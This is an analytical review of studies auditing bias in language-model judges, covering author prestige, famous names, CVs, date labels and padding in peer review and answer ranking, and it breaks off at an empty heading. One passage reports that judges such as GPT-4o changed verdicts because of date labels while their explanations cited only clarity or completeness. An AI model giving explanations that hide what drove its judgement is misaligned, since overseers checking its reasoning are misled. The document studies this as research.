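In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026) used 252 papers from 21 subfields submitted to ICLR 2025, half of them accepted and half rejected. They gave each model the full text of a paper with one invented author, affiliated with one of 16 real institutions. They told the model to be very selective and asked for a short review and a rating from 1 to 10. Eight of the institutions rank high in international tables, including MIT, Cambridge and Tsinghua. The other eight rank lower, including Savannah State University in the United States, the University of Rostock in Germany and the University of Gondar in Ethiopia.

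Each institution appeared once with a man's name and once with a woman's, so every paper had 16 versions from the stronger group and 16 from the weaker one. Comparing each version in one group with each version in the other gives 256 comparisons per paper.

The nine models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, QwQ 32B, two Llama 3.1 models, two Mistral models and two small models distilled from DeepSeek R1. Macharla Vasu and colleagues write that all nine came out before the conference's submission deadline, but DeepSeek released the R1 models in January 2025, months after that deadline. The training data for some models may therefore have included the papers or their public reviews. That might weaken an invented author's influence, but it can't explain why one invented author did better than another.

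### Hard and soft ratings

Before a model outputs a rating, it assigns a probability to each possible number. The hard rating is the single most probable number, which is what a user would see. The soft rating is the average of all the possible numbers, weighted by their probabilities:

soft rating = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

Suppose a model is choosing only between 6 and 7:

| Version | Chance of a 6 | Chance of a 7 | Hard rating | Soft rating |
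| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paper A, stronger institution | 70% | 30% | 6 | 6.30 |
| Paper A, weaker institution | 75% | 25% | 6 | 6.25 |
| Paper B, stronger institution | 48% | 52% | 7 | 6.52 |
| Paper B, weaker institution | 52% | 48% | 6 | 6.48 |

The hard ratings for paper A are tied, although the model slightly favours the stronger institution. For paper B, the hard ratings differ by a whole point, although the model's preference is even smaller. Hard ratings therefore hide most small shifts and exaggerate the few that cross a boundary between ratings.

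These are the results for three of the models on accepted papers. The last column leaves out ties.

| Model and rating | Stronger group higher | Weaker group higher | Tie | Stronger group's share of untied comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, hard | 25.2% | 7.4% | 67.4% | 77% |
| Ministral 8B, hard | 4.3% | 1.5% | 94.2% | 74% |
| Ministral 8B, soft | 68.6% | 26.6% | 4.8% | 72% |
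| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B, hard | 12.8% | 9.4% | 77.8% | 58% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B, soft | 53.0% | 44.1% | 2.9% | 55% |

All nine models favoured the stronger group. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also ran a test that counted each paper once, apparently leaving out ties. In that test, the stronger group did better on 64.5% to 94.2% of papers, depending on the model, so chance is very unlikely to explain the result.

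They also conclude from the jump in Ministral's figure, from 4.3% to 68.6%, that the soft ratings reveal a much stronger hidden bias, which training after the initial stage may have masked without removing. But the weaker group's figure jumped too, from 1.5% to 26.6%. The stronger group won about the same share of untied comparisons on soft ratings as on hard ones, and the same is roughly true of the other models with soft ratings. Rounding to a whole number would hide small shifts in any model's ratings, whether or not anyone had trained it to appear fair.

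Wins on soft ratings also don't measure the size of the effect, because a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of two points. The hard ratings allow a rough estimate. If most untied pairs differ by one point, a stronger institution raised an accepted paper's rating on the 1-to-10 scale by an average of about 0.18 points with Gemini, 0.09 with GPT-4o mini and 0.03 with Ministral.

Many of the untied pairs probably reflect noise. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues kept the author at MIT and changed only a man's name to a woman's, GPT-4o mini gave accepted papers a different hard rating 18% of the time, compared with 21% when they changed the institution. The rating changes after gender swaps went almost equally in both directions, while those after institution swaps mostly favoured the stronger institution.

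Even small shifts in ratings can change decisions. For four of the models, the researchers set an acceptance threshold from ratings made without author details, then counted how many papers crossed it once an author was shown. With Gemini, 17.5% of accepted papers fell below the threshold when the author was at a weaker institution, and 10.3% did when the author was at a stronger one. Among rejected papers, 10.3% rose above it with a weaker institution and 16.7% with a stronger one. If these are shares of the 126 accepted and 126 rejected papers, a stronger institution led to a net 17 more acceptances out of 252 than a weaker one with Gemini, and 8 to 12 more with the other three models.

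Adding author details had a less consistent effect. Whether the institution was stronger or weaker, QwQ accepted more papers overall than it did without author details, while the two DeepSeek models accepted fewer.

### Country, seniority and publication record

Four of the eight weaker institutions are in Vietnam, Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Nigeria, and none of the stronger ones is in a comparably poor country. The invented authors also had names common in the institution's country, so moving a paper from MIT to the University of Lagos changed its author's name from Liam Smith to Musa Adebayo. The comparison therefore mixes academic rank with national wealth and the author's apparent origin.

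All eight weaker institutions faced the same eight opponents, and Savannah State won the fewest comparisons in five of the nine models. It is in the United States and its authors had the same American names as MIT's, so national wealth and foreign names can't fully explain its results. However, Savannah State is a historically Black university, so models may associate it with race as well as rank.

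Country probably matters to some extent. In the weaker group, a German or American university won most often with six of the nine models. In the stronger group, Peking or Tsinghua won least often with seven of them, though both are among the world's leading universities in computer science. Comparing American institutions only with each other would better isolate the effect of rank.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues also changed the author's career stage and publication record while keeping the name and institution fixed. With the author at a stronger institution, GPT-4o mini gave 43% of accepted papers a higher hard rating when the author had 100 top-tier publications than when the author had none, and it gave no accepted paper a lower one. Ministral gave 8% a higher rating and 3% a lower one. According to the article's main text, every model favoured the longer record in at least 20% to 50%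 of comparisons, but the detailed results include figures as low as 6%.

Seniority had a similar effect in some models. When papers were attributed to a stronger institution, Gemini rated 41% of accepted papers higher with a senior researcher as the author than with an undergraduate, and rated 5% of them lower. Llama 3.1 70B favoured the senior researcher on 1.6% of papers and the undergraduate on another 1.6%.

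For accepted papers, the publication record had a larger net effect than the institution in all nine models. Experiments on people show a similar pattern, with large effects for a laureate's name and small effects for a university's name.

Some of the reviews mention the affiliation. Gemini wrote that a paper from the University of Lagos raised a concern about resources. QwQ called MIT, Carnegie Mellon and ETH Zurich good signs. In one review it described Dong A University, in Vietnam, as one "I don't recognize as a top institution, but that shouldn't bias the review", and gave the paper a 6. It gave the same paper a 7 under MIT. In a few cases QwQ favored the less prestigious institution. It once suggested that a paper from Savannah State might be the author's first major submission, and rated it above the MIT version. Because the researchers selected these examples, they don't show how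 often models refer to the institution while judging.

### Ten papers and 402,500 responses

Howell and colleagues used only American universities, two elite and two less prestigious ones nearby, so country can't explain differences between them. They paired each of 40 invented names with all four universities, so the names can't explain the differences either. The manuscripts were ten recent articles from *PNAS*, a leading general science journal, which they lightly reworded because the model had identified some of the real authors.

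GPT-4o mini judged every combination of name, university and manuscript 50 times on each of five tasks, for a total of 400,000 responses. It gave another 2,500 responses, 500 per task, to versions without an author.

The best-known result concerns the reviewer's recommendation to reject:

| Author details | Recommended rejection |
| --- | --- |
| None | 8.2% |
| Less prestigious university | 6.9% |
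| Prestigious university | 6.4% |

The model rejected fewer papers when it saw an author, but among those papers it rejected slightly more from less prestigious universities. After statistical adjustment, Howell and colleagues estimated that showing a white man at a prestigious university, the reference group in their regression, lowered the rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points compared with showing no author details. A less prestigious university raised the rate by 0.5 points compared with a prestigious one. Papers from less prestigious universities still did better than papers with no author details, so most of the 1.7 points can't be a reward for prestige.

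The first effect is also uncertain, because it depends on only 500 responses without an author, 41 of them rejections. Comparing the two rates directly gives a p-value of 0.218, so chance could easily produce a difference this large. The adjusted estimate looks far more precise, partly because it compares responses to the same manuscript. But its margin of error is calculated by grouping responses by author name, and all 500 responses without an author appear to count as one group, so the true margin is probably wider.

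The 0.5-point effect of low prestige (p = 0.045) comes almost entirely from the three biology papers, where the estimate is 1.6 points. For the other seven papers, it is close to zero. Desk rejections were even less informative. The model never rejected a physical or social science paper at this stage, and its overall rejection rate was almost exactly 10% whatever the affiliation. This suggests that it rejected one biology paper nearly every time and the other nine papers almost never, so there were no close decisions that a name could have changed.

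The evidence for an effect on quality scores is stronger. Acting as editor, the model gave papers from prestigious universities an average of 82.5 out of 100 and the others 81.7. As reviewer, it gave them 72.4 and 72.0. These differences correspond to a Cohen's d of roughly 0.05 to 0.1, which is about the largest effect that Nielsen's experiment could not rule out when scientists rated abstracts under different universities' names. The comparison is loose because Nielsen's figure is relative to differences between people, while this one is relative to variation in one model's scores.

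### What changed between versions

In September 2025, Howell and colleagues reported that papers from less prestigious universities were significantly more likely to be rejected, even though their quality scores were nearly the same. They attributed the rejections mainly to prestige rather than to the model's assessment of quality. They also wrote that showing the author cut rejections from 6.7% to 5.0%, but 6.7% was the average over all responses, and the rate without an author was 8.2%.

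The August 2026 version instead calls the lower quality scores the most robust result and describes most of the effects on rejection as fragile. The estimated penalty in the editor's quality score also fell from 1.6% to 1.0%.

The emphasis changed mainly because of a correction for multiple tests. The researchers ran 65 tests on separate fields of science. If names had no effect, 65 independent tests would still produce at least one "significant" result (p < 0.05) about 96% of the time. The researchers corrected for this with Holm's method, which orders the p-values from smallest to largest and requires the smallest to be below 0.05/65, or about 0.0008, the next below 0.05/64, and so on until one fails.

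The editor's lower scores for less prestigious universities survive this correction in all three fields, at 0.5% in the physical sciences, 1.1% in biology and 1.7% in the social sciences. The reviewer's lower scores survive only in the physical sciences. No effect of prestige on rejection survives in any single field, and the 1.6-point estimate for biology was not significant even before correction.

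One result on rejection remains significant after correction. Women did worse relative to men at less prestigious universities than at prestigious ones, by 1.6 points in rejections and 0.6% in the reviewer's score. The gap between men and women is not significant on its own in either group of universities after correction, so the secure finding is that the two gaps differ.

The correction accounts for the number of tests but not the number of papers. As with Huber's single manuscript, collecting more responses can't show how the effect varies across untested papers. Howell and colleagues expect the penalty to persist and perhaps widen for weaker manuscripts, since published *PNAS* articles are far from the point of rejection, but they had no weaker manuscripts to test.

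### Invented CVs as a probe of assumptions

Howell and colleagues had a model write 8,000 CVs for their fictitious authors to learn what it assumes about academics at different universities. Each request gave a name, field and university, and the model supplied details such as rank, tenure status and number of publications. Because these people don't exist, any consistent difference between their careers must come from the model or the request.

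The model gave authors at prestigious universities an average of 39 publications and those at the other universities 15. It also gave the first group more citations and assigned them tenure, a permanent post, far more often. Tenure is actually more common at less research-intensive institutions, so the model reversed the real difference.

The probe has two weaknesses as an explanation of the reviews. First, a different model, GPT-4.1 nano, wrote the CVs. Second, the request stated whether the university was prestigious, along with the author's gender and race, while the reviewer saw only the name and the university. When asked for a realistic career, GPT-4.1 nano may have been following the prestige label it was given.

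The results for gender also count against a simple link between a model's assumptions about careers and its judgements of papers. In the CVs, 55% of men and 31% of women had tenure, yet the reviewing model treated men and women almost identically on average. Howell and colleagues suggest that later training may have suppressed one link and left the other, but the experiment can't distinguish this from other explanations.

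### Famous economists

In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) found a much larger effect from personal fame. They took three papers from each of 110 economics journals and prepared 27 versions of each paper. Ten versions carried the name of a leading economist (five men and five women), ten carried a randomly generated name, six carried the name of a university, and one had no author information. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B rated every version once, on a six-point scale from definite rejection to acceptance without changes.

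GPT-4o mini rated papers 0.39 points higher with a top male economist's name than with no name (95% interval about 0.31 to 0.47). This difference is larger than the gap between its ratings of papers from the top 25 journals and papers from journals ranked 51st to 75th. It is also about two-thirds of the standard deviation of its ratings across papers, close to the 0.6 standard deviations that the laureate's name added over no name in Huber's experiment. But the standard deviation for GPT-4o mini is based on averages of three ratings, which vary less than single ratings, so the comparable figure is probably somewhat lower than two-thirds.

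Gemma and Llama also favoured the famous economists, but Claude didn't. Random names did no better or worse than no name, so the models were responding to who the author was, not just to the presence of a name. An earlier version of the study also included lesser-known economists, and the models rated the prominent ones significantly higher.

GPT-4o mini, Gemma and Llama also gave leading women lower ratings than leading men. Pataranutaporn and colleagues interpret this as a penalty for women, but the five women may be less famous than the five men. There was no penalty for women among the random names, which carry no fame.

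All four models rated papers higher when they were attributed to MIT or Harvard than when they had no affiliation. Gemma rated them lower when they were attributed to universities in Singapore, Thailand and South Africa. Singapore is rich, so poverty can't fully explain the penalty. But the design doesn't separate a university's reputation in economics from its location, because every high-status university was in the United States or Britain and every lower-status one was elsewhere.

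### Strong and weak CVs on the same abstract

*Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring* (Sajeva and Merialdo, 2026) tested whether an author's CV affects how language models score an abstract. A model wrote two CVs, one impressive and one not, for the first author of each of 500 recent abstracts. Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each abstract on ten criteria with the author's name alone, then with each CV. A separate experiment assigned 1,000 abstracts to famous people in the same field, such as Nobel laureates, and measured how the scores changed.

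They report that author information systematically distorted the scores, raising some and lowering others, with a similar pattern in mathematics, physics, economics, computer science and quantitative biology. Using both strong and weak CVs was a useful control, because if the models were reacting only to a longer request, both should have moved the scores in the same direction.

A CV may affect scores partly because a judge who receives one with an abstract could reasonably suppose that the person asking wants it considered. Telling the model to score only the text would help test this explanation. The explanation fits the famous names less well, since papers ordinarily carry an author's name.

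Sajeva and Merialdo also found that the smaller models were less influenced by author information than the larger ones, and suggest that greater knowledge may make a model more susceptible. This makes sense for famous names, since a model can't favour a mathematician who was absent from its training data. It explains less about the CVs, which supplied their information directly. The four models also came from three developers and differ in much besides size, so size may not be the cause.

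Macharla Vasu's results allow a cleaner comparison because both models come from the same family. On soft ratings of accepted papers, the stronger institutions won 60% of untied comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B and 67% with Llama 3.1 70B. This weakly supports the idea that larger models are more susceptible to prestige bias, but the trend may not hold for the models of 2026, which are much more capable and are trained differently.

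### Small and null results

The first well-known audit found little affiliation bias. In 2024, von Wedel and colleagues combined 30 abstracts with 30 affiliations and asked GPT-3.5 to accept or reject each one. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that acceptance rates differed by 1.7 percentage points between more and less prestigious affiliations, compared with 12.5 points in earlier reports on human reviewers.

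The people and the model judged different abstracts under different conditions, so the comparison can't support Shen and colleagues' conclusion that models reduce affiliation bias to a negligible level. But it shows that affiliation had little effect on an early model's judgments when the model had only an abstract and a yes-or-no choice.

Shen and colleagues then ran their own test on 200 papers about organ transplants. Five open models, from Mistral 7B to Llama 3.3 70B, saw each paper with no affiliation, with the US National Institutes of Health as its affiliation, and with the Walter Reed Army Institute as its affiliation. The models guessed whether the paper's journal ranked in the top, second, third or bottom quarter of its field. No model's guesses had a statistically significant association with affiliation, and the measured associations were all weak.

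This result is weak evidence against prestige bias. The Walter Reed Army Institute came last in the citation ranking the researchers used, but it is a well-known medical research centre, so its name might not count against a paper. The models were also poor at the task, naming the right quarter 25% to 35% of the time, when random guessing would be right 25% of the time. They put most papers in the middle two quarters. An affiliation could have slightly improved a model's assessment of a paper without moving the paper into another quarter.

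The test could also have missed a sizeable effect. Llama 3.3 placed 24% of papers in the top quarter when the affiliation was the National Institutes of Health and 20.5% when it was Walter Reed. Treating the two sets of guesses as independent gives a 95% interval for the difference of about −5 to 12 percentage points. That range includes zero, von Wedel's 1.7 points and effects several times larger. Because both sets covered the same papers, a better analysis would have counted how many moved up or down when the affiliation changed.

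The results for Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 came closest to statistical significance because of how the models rated papers with no affiliation, not because they favoured the prestigious institution. Gemma put unusually many of these papers in the bottom quarter, while Qwen put unusually many in the top quarter. Those quarters contained so few papers that these patterns may well be noise.

### Why the results differ

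Three of the audits tested GPT-4o mini, so their designs can be compared with the model held constant. The last column divides each difference by the range of the scale.

| Audit | Comparison | Difference in rating | Share of the scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Macharla Vasu and colleagues | Stronger or weaker institution | About 0.09, from 1 to 10 | 1% |
| Howell and colleagues, as editor | Prestigious or less prestigious university | 0.83, from 1 to 100 | 0.8% |
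| Howell and colleagues, as reviewer | Prestigious or less prestigious university | 0.36, from 1 to 100 | 0.4% |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | Top male economist or no name | 0.39, from 1 to 6 | 8% |

The two audits of institutions agree quite well, although one paired machine-learning submissions with institutions around the world and the other paired published articles with four American universities. Their main results look different mainly because one reports how often the stronger group won and the other reports percentage changes. A famous economist's name had an effect roughly ten times as large as the institutional effects. The strength of the cue seems to explain much of the disagreement between studies, as it did in the experiments on people.

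Differences between models explain some of the rest. Famous economists' names didn't affect Claude 3.5 Haiku's judgments but did affect those of three other models, and the DeepSeek models in Macharla Vasu's audit favoured strong institutions much less consistently than Gemini did. A result for one model is therefore a poor guide to how another will behave, even if the two were released within a year of each other.

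A half-point shift can show up in a score out of 100, but it changes a yes-or-no decision only for papers near the threshold. This may be why Howell and colleagues found a clear effect on scores and an uncertain one on rejections. In most of the models Macharla Vasu tested, the bias was somewhat larger for rejected papers than for accepted ones, so audits of published work may understate the bias in reviews of ordinary submissions.

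Llama 3.3 70B favoured famous economists and elite universities in one audit but showed no significant affiliation bias in the transplant study. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the transplant study used a weaker contrast, a coarser answer and fewer papers. It could have missed a difference of ten percentage points, so its null result doesn't cancel the positive result from the more precise audit.

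### Labels naming AI laboratories

AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind also publish research, and their names may carry as much prestige in machine learning as MIT's. Human reviewers at WSDM seemed to favour papers from top technology companies, though the size of that effect is in doubt. None of the audits above put the names of competing AI laboratories on the same text. The nearest evidence is work by Germani and Spitale (2025), cited by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, in which naming a source was enough to change models' evaluations, depending on the author's apparent nationality.

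Pataranutaporn and colleagues had six AI models write 120 economics papers, and those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet generally got the highest ratings. But the judges didn't know which model had written which paper, and the texts differed, so the study compared the papers themselves. A test of the effect of developers' names would put each name on the same paper in turn.

Such a test has a complication that universities don't present, because the judge also comes from a laboratory. Suppose a judge made by laboratory A rates a text 0.4 points higher when the label names A than when it names B. That could be respect for A's reputation or a preference for its own developer. The experimenter would also need a judge made by B. If that judge favours the A label by 0.2 points, and both judges have the same respect for A and equally strong preferences for their own makers, then:

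advantage of A's reputation = (0.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.3

preference for own developer = (0.4 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.1

With only two judges, any other difference between them could produce the same numbers, so a convincing test would need several from each laboratory.

Labels that name a particular model raise two more problems. They indicate that a machine wrote the text, which may affect a judge's rating regardless of the developer's reputation. They also often include a version number, so a judge that rates a paper higher when it is labelled "GPT-6" than when it is labelled "GPT-4" may be responding to recency rather than prestige. If the judge was trained before GPT-6 existed, the higher number would be its only information about that model.

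## Tests that add a date label or extra text for language-model judges

Researchers have attached invented dates to texts to test whether language-model judges prefer texts that look recent. A date makes a text look new more directly than a version number does. Other researchers have padded texts with words that add no content. In both kinds of test, the experimenter chooses which text gets the addition, as in a name swap.

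### What a controlled addition can show

Suppose a judge's score depends on a text's quality and also, wrongly, on its length:

score = quality + b × length

Someone who only compares the scores of existing texts will find this slope:

observed slope = b + change in quality per unit of length

A correlation between length and score can exaggerate a length bias or hide it. Suppose the bias, b, is 0.2 points per 100 words. If quality rises by 0.3 points per 100 words, scores rise by 0.5 points, but only 0.2 of that is bias. If quality instead falls by 0.2 points per 100 words, long texts score no higher than short ones. Adding 100 words of filler to one text doesn't improve its quality, so if the score rises, length is the likely reason. Changing only the date label on a text is useful for the same reason, because a paper from 2026 usually differs from one from 1990 in much more than its date.

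In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) designed a test of several cues for seven judges, using answers to 4,500 benchmark questions. They made versions of the answers with a prefix such as "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:", with a few extra explanatory phrases, or with a plausible academic-style citation. Because extra phrases, unlike a prefix, change the answer itself, the researchers also had people check that the padded answers were still as good as the originals.

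### Invented dates on search results

*Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models as rerankers, which improve the order of a simpler search engine's results. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, two Llama 3 models and two Qwen 2.5 models, and the test used 129 queries from two public test collections.

For each query, the model first ranked 100 passages without dates. Fang and colleagues then put an invented publication date at the start of each passage. The passage in last place got 1 January 2025, and each passage above it got a date one year earlier, so the one in first place was dated 1926. The model then ranked the dated list. A model that sorted only by date, newest first, would have reversed the original order.

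All seven models moved passages with newer dates towards the top. The average date of the top ten passages became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer, depending on the model and the collection, and that of the top 50 became 0.3 to 1.3 years newer. Rankings by Qwen2.5 72B and GPT-4o changed least, and those by Llama 3 8B changed most.

These shifts are small, since sorting by date would have made the top ten 90 years newer on average. GPT-4o's shift on one collection was 1.3 years. Replacing the passage in seventh place with the one in 20th, which was dated 13 years later, would change the average of the top ten by that much.

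The design also makes any reshuffling look like recency bias. The oldest dates all start at the top, so any passage that moves into the top ten has a newer date than the one it replaces. A model that shuffled the list at random would make the top ten 45 years newer without any preference for new dates. Adding text to the passages, or ranking the list a second time, might change the order a little. Fang and colleagues report no second ranking without dates, so it isn't clear how much of the shift comes from such changes.

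They point out that the upper part of the list became newer, the lower part became older and the middle barely changed. Random reshuffling would produce the same pattern, because it pulls every part of the list towards the average date. A better check would be to repeat the test with the newest dates at the top. Reshuffling would then make the top ten older, while a preference for new dates would leave the order unchanged.

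In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues asked four of the models which of two passages was more relevant, using pairs that human assessors had given the same relevance grade. They then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, and asked again. On average, Qwen2.5 72B reversed 8.9% of its choices, Qwen2.5 7B 12.1%, Llama 3 70B 21.0% and Llama 3 8B 25.2%.

Some of these choices were probably so close that any added text could have reversed them. Giving the newer date to the passage the model already preferred would have shown how often that happens. But the figures could also be too low, because the passages stayed in the same order, and a model that tends to pick whichever comes first would have made the same choice regardless of the dates.

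The larger model in each family was less affected overall, whereas there were some signs in the audits of author names that larger models are more susceptible to prestige. This difference may arise because recognising a name takes knowledge, while any model can read a year. Smaller models may also be less consistent.

### Answers labelled 1950 or 2025

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) dealt with the reshuffling problem by having the judge compare each pair of texts twice, with the date labels swapped the second time. The test used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of lay explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. The judge read both texts, followed by a line saying that one was written "recently (in 2025)" and another saying that the other was written "a long time ago (in 1950)". The judge then chose the better text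 and briefly explained why.

That study, from September 2025, used two judges, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, February 2026) extended it to six. GPT-4o's date results are the same in both papers, so the later one doesn't replicate them independently.

Both papers measure the effect with a verdict shift rate, which they describe in two ways. One description is the proportion of verdicts that change when the labels are exchanged. The other, which the reported numbers follow, is a difference between two percentages:

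verdict shift rate = share choosing text 1 when it is labelled new − share choosing text 1 when it is labelled old

On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when that answer had the 2025 label and 42% of the time when it had the 1950 label, so its verdict shift rate is 30 points. Overall, GPT-4o chose the answer with the newer label 65% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge.

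The two descriptions give different numbers because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the difference:

verdict shift rate = share of pairs where the verdict follows the new label − share where it follows the old label

proportion of verdicts changed = the sum of the same two shares

GPT-4o's 30 points could mean that 30% of its verdicts changed, all in favour of the newer label. They could also mean that 58% changed to follow the newer label and 28% to follow the older one, for a total of 86%. The published rate is therefore the minimum share of verdicts that depended on the labels. Even if 86% changed, a 95% interval for the 30 points would run from about 13 to 47, so chance doesn't explain the preference for the newer label.

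The acknowledgment rate is the share of a judge's explanations that explicitly mention the label. The table gives results for five of the six judges in the 2026 paper.

| Judge | Shift towards newer label, factual answers | Acknowledgment rate, factual answers | Shift towards newer label, stories | Acknowledgment rate, stories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
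| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 points | 0% | 9 points | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 points | 46% | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 points | 0% | 14 points | 0% |

Claude 3 Haiku had the largest shift on stories, 71 points, meaning it chose the story with the newer label about 86% of the time. It never mentioned the label either. The smallest shift was 4 points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash on stories in the 2025 paper. With only 100 pairs, that could easily be chance.

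### What the judges' explanations leave out

In at least 30 of the 100 factual pairs, GPT-4o's verdict depended on the labels, yet none of its 200 explanations mentioned the labels. Marioriyad and colleagues report that the judges instead cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness. The instructions asked only for a brief explanation, so leaving out the date isn't necessarily concealment. But someone checking the explanations for recency bias would have found no sign of it.

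On factual questions, Gemma and Qwen often mentioned the dates, and their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points. The instructions didn't tell the judges to ignore the dates, so a judge could openly count a newer date in an answer's favour. On stories, their verdicts shifted almost as much, but the two models rarely or never mentioned the dates.

A mention doesn't prove that a label had an effect, either. When Marioriyad and colleagues labelled factual answers as written by a Black or a white person, 25% of Gemma's explanations and 46% of Qwen's mentioned the label, but their verdicts shifted by 0 and 3 points, respectively. The acknowledgment rate also covers all of a judge's explanations, including those for pairs where the verdict stayed the same, so it doesn't measure how often a judge acknowledged a label that changed its verdict.

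### Expert, human, language model, unknown

The same researchers also labelled the source of each text. They report that judges most preferred texts labelled as the work of an expert, then those labelled as the work of a human, then a language model, then an unknown source.

The best-supported step in this ordering is the preference for humans over language models. On stories, all six judges in the 2026 paper favoured the human label, by 7 to 45 points. The evidence that judges prefer a language model to an unknown source is much weaker. Those shifts were 2 to 5 points, and any one of them could be chance, though all were in the same direction.

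On factual questions, GPT-4o preferred an expert's answer to one from an unknown source by 18 points, and a human's answer to one from an unknown source by 7. It would probably also prefer an expert's answer to an unspecified human's, but nobody compared the two directly, and this inference rests on one model and one set of questions.

The low rank of language models could distort any test of AI laboratories' prestige. If judges mark a text down because a label such as "GPT-6" reveals a machine author, that penalty would hide some of the benefit of the company's reputation.

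### From search results to science

The texts in these tests are search passages, explanations for lay readers and short stories, not scientific papers. Two Reddit answers to the same question may be about equally good, so a label could easily decide which one a judge prefers. A full paper gives a judge more information, so a date might matter less.

The dates on the labels were also far apart. A hiring committee is more likely to compare papers from 2021 and 2025 than from 1950 and 2025, and a 75-year gap may have an effect that a four-year gap doesn't. Fang's ranking experiment included smaller gaps, because neighbouring passages were one year apart and the model saw only ten passages at a time, but in that experiment reshuffling could be mistaken for recency bias.

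Preferring the newer answer to a factual question can be sensible, as in the students' choice between cancer studies from 1968 and 2018. All five judges in the table shifted more on factual answers than on stories, as one would expect if they treated the date partly as evidence. The 2026 paper reports stronger effects on stories for nearly every kind of label, including dates, but the date results for these five judges show the opposite.

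Relevance can't fully explain the preference for newer dates, because the judges also favoured the newer label on stories, and a story's date is little guide to how well it is written. The story results are therefore better evidence of an unjustified preference, even though stories are further from science. They are not conclusive, because the judge may assume that it is meant to consider the date, just as it may assume this about the CVs attached to abstracts.

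*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) provides correlational evidence about dates in scientific writing. It analysed 12,249 comparisons between AI-written answers to scientific questions. A pool of 102 researchers had judged the pairs, and four language models judged the same pairs. Neither the researchers nor any of the models showed a significant preference for answers that cited newer or older work.

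This is only weak evidence against recency bias. The two answers in each pair drew on the same retrieved papers, and about 80% of all citations were to work published after 2019, so most pairs probably differed little in the age of their sources. The age of an answer's citations is also much less noticeable than a line giving the answer's date.

### Padding an answer

Tests of length came earlier, including one in the 2023 paper *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues. They selected 23 chatbot answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and inserted the new version before the original, so that a list of five items became a list of ten. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 did so in two. All three models are now obsolete, but the test showed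 early on that judges could differ greatly in how often they favored padding.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, ran a larger test on newer models. It used 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. Five judges could choose either answer or declare a tie, and the measure of bias was:

preference for padding = share choosing the longer answer − share choosing the shorter one

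The score runs from −1 to 1, and an unbiased judge would get 0. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.24. GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. Claude's score comes from a net difference of only six pairs, so its apparent preference for shorter answers may be due to chance.

One passage in Soumik's paper contradicts these figures by saying that all the models preferred the shorter answer. It appears to be left over from an earlier calculation that confused an answer's length with its position in the pair.

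Padding also made the reviews in the NeurIPS 2022 trial about 2.8 times as long. The padded reviews had a 64% chance of getting the higher score, which is 0.64 − 0.36, or 0.28, on Soumik's scale. This puts the human evaluators in the middle of the models' range, close to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The comparison is rough because each person saw only one version of a review, while the models saw both answers side by side, which should make the repetition easier to spot.

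Soumik also gave the judges 25 pairs in which one answer was complete and the other was cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. This is evidence that Claude and GPT-4o don't simply favour short answers. It is much weaker evidence about the Gemini and Llama models, because a judge that always picked the longer text would have got every pair right.

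Results from correlations look quite different. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and calculated the correlation between the judge's verdict and the difference in length between two answers. It was below 0.011 for every judge, and they conclude that this bias is now small. All five of Soumik's judges were among the 21:

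| Judge | Preference for padding (Soumik) | Correlation between length and verdict (Norman and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

Three of these models preferred padded answers, but the correlations don't show it. The two studies used different questions and instructions, which may explain some of the disagreement. But a correlation could also miss the bias if the longer answers in the collection happened to be slightly worse, or if the differences in quality were large enough to hide it. The tiny correlations for the newer models are therefore poor evidence that padding wouldn't affect their judgments.

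Padding can also lower a score. In tests of one automated scoring system, *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) reports that adding a second copy of a response reduced its score by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Restating the scenario or naming the skill being tested made almost no difference, and adding certain formulaic phrases raised scores slightly. The effect of extra text therefore depends on its content as well as its length.

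### Padding a review or rewriting a paper

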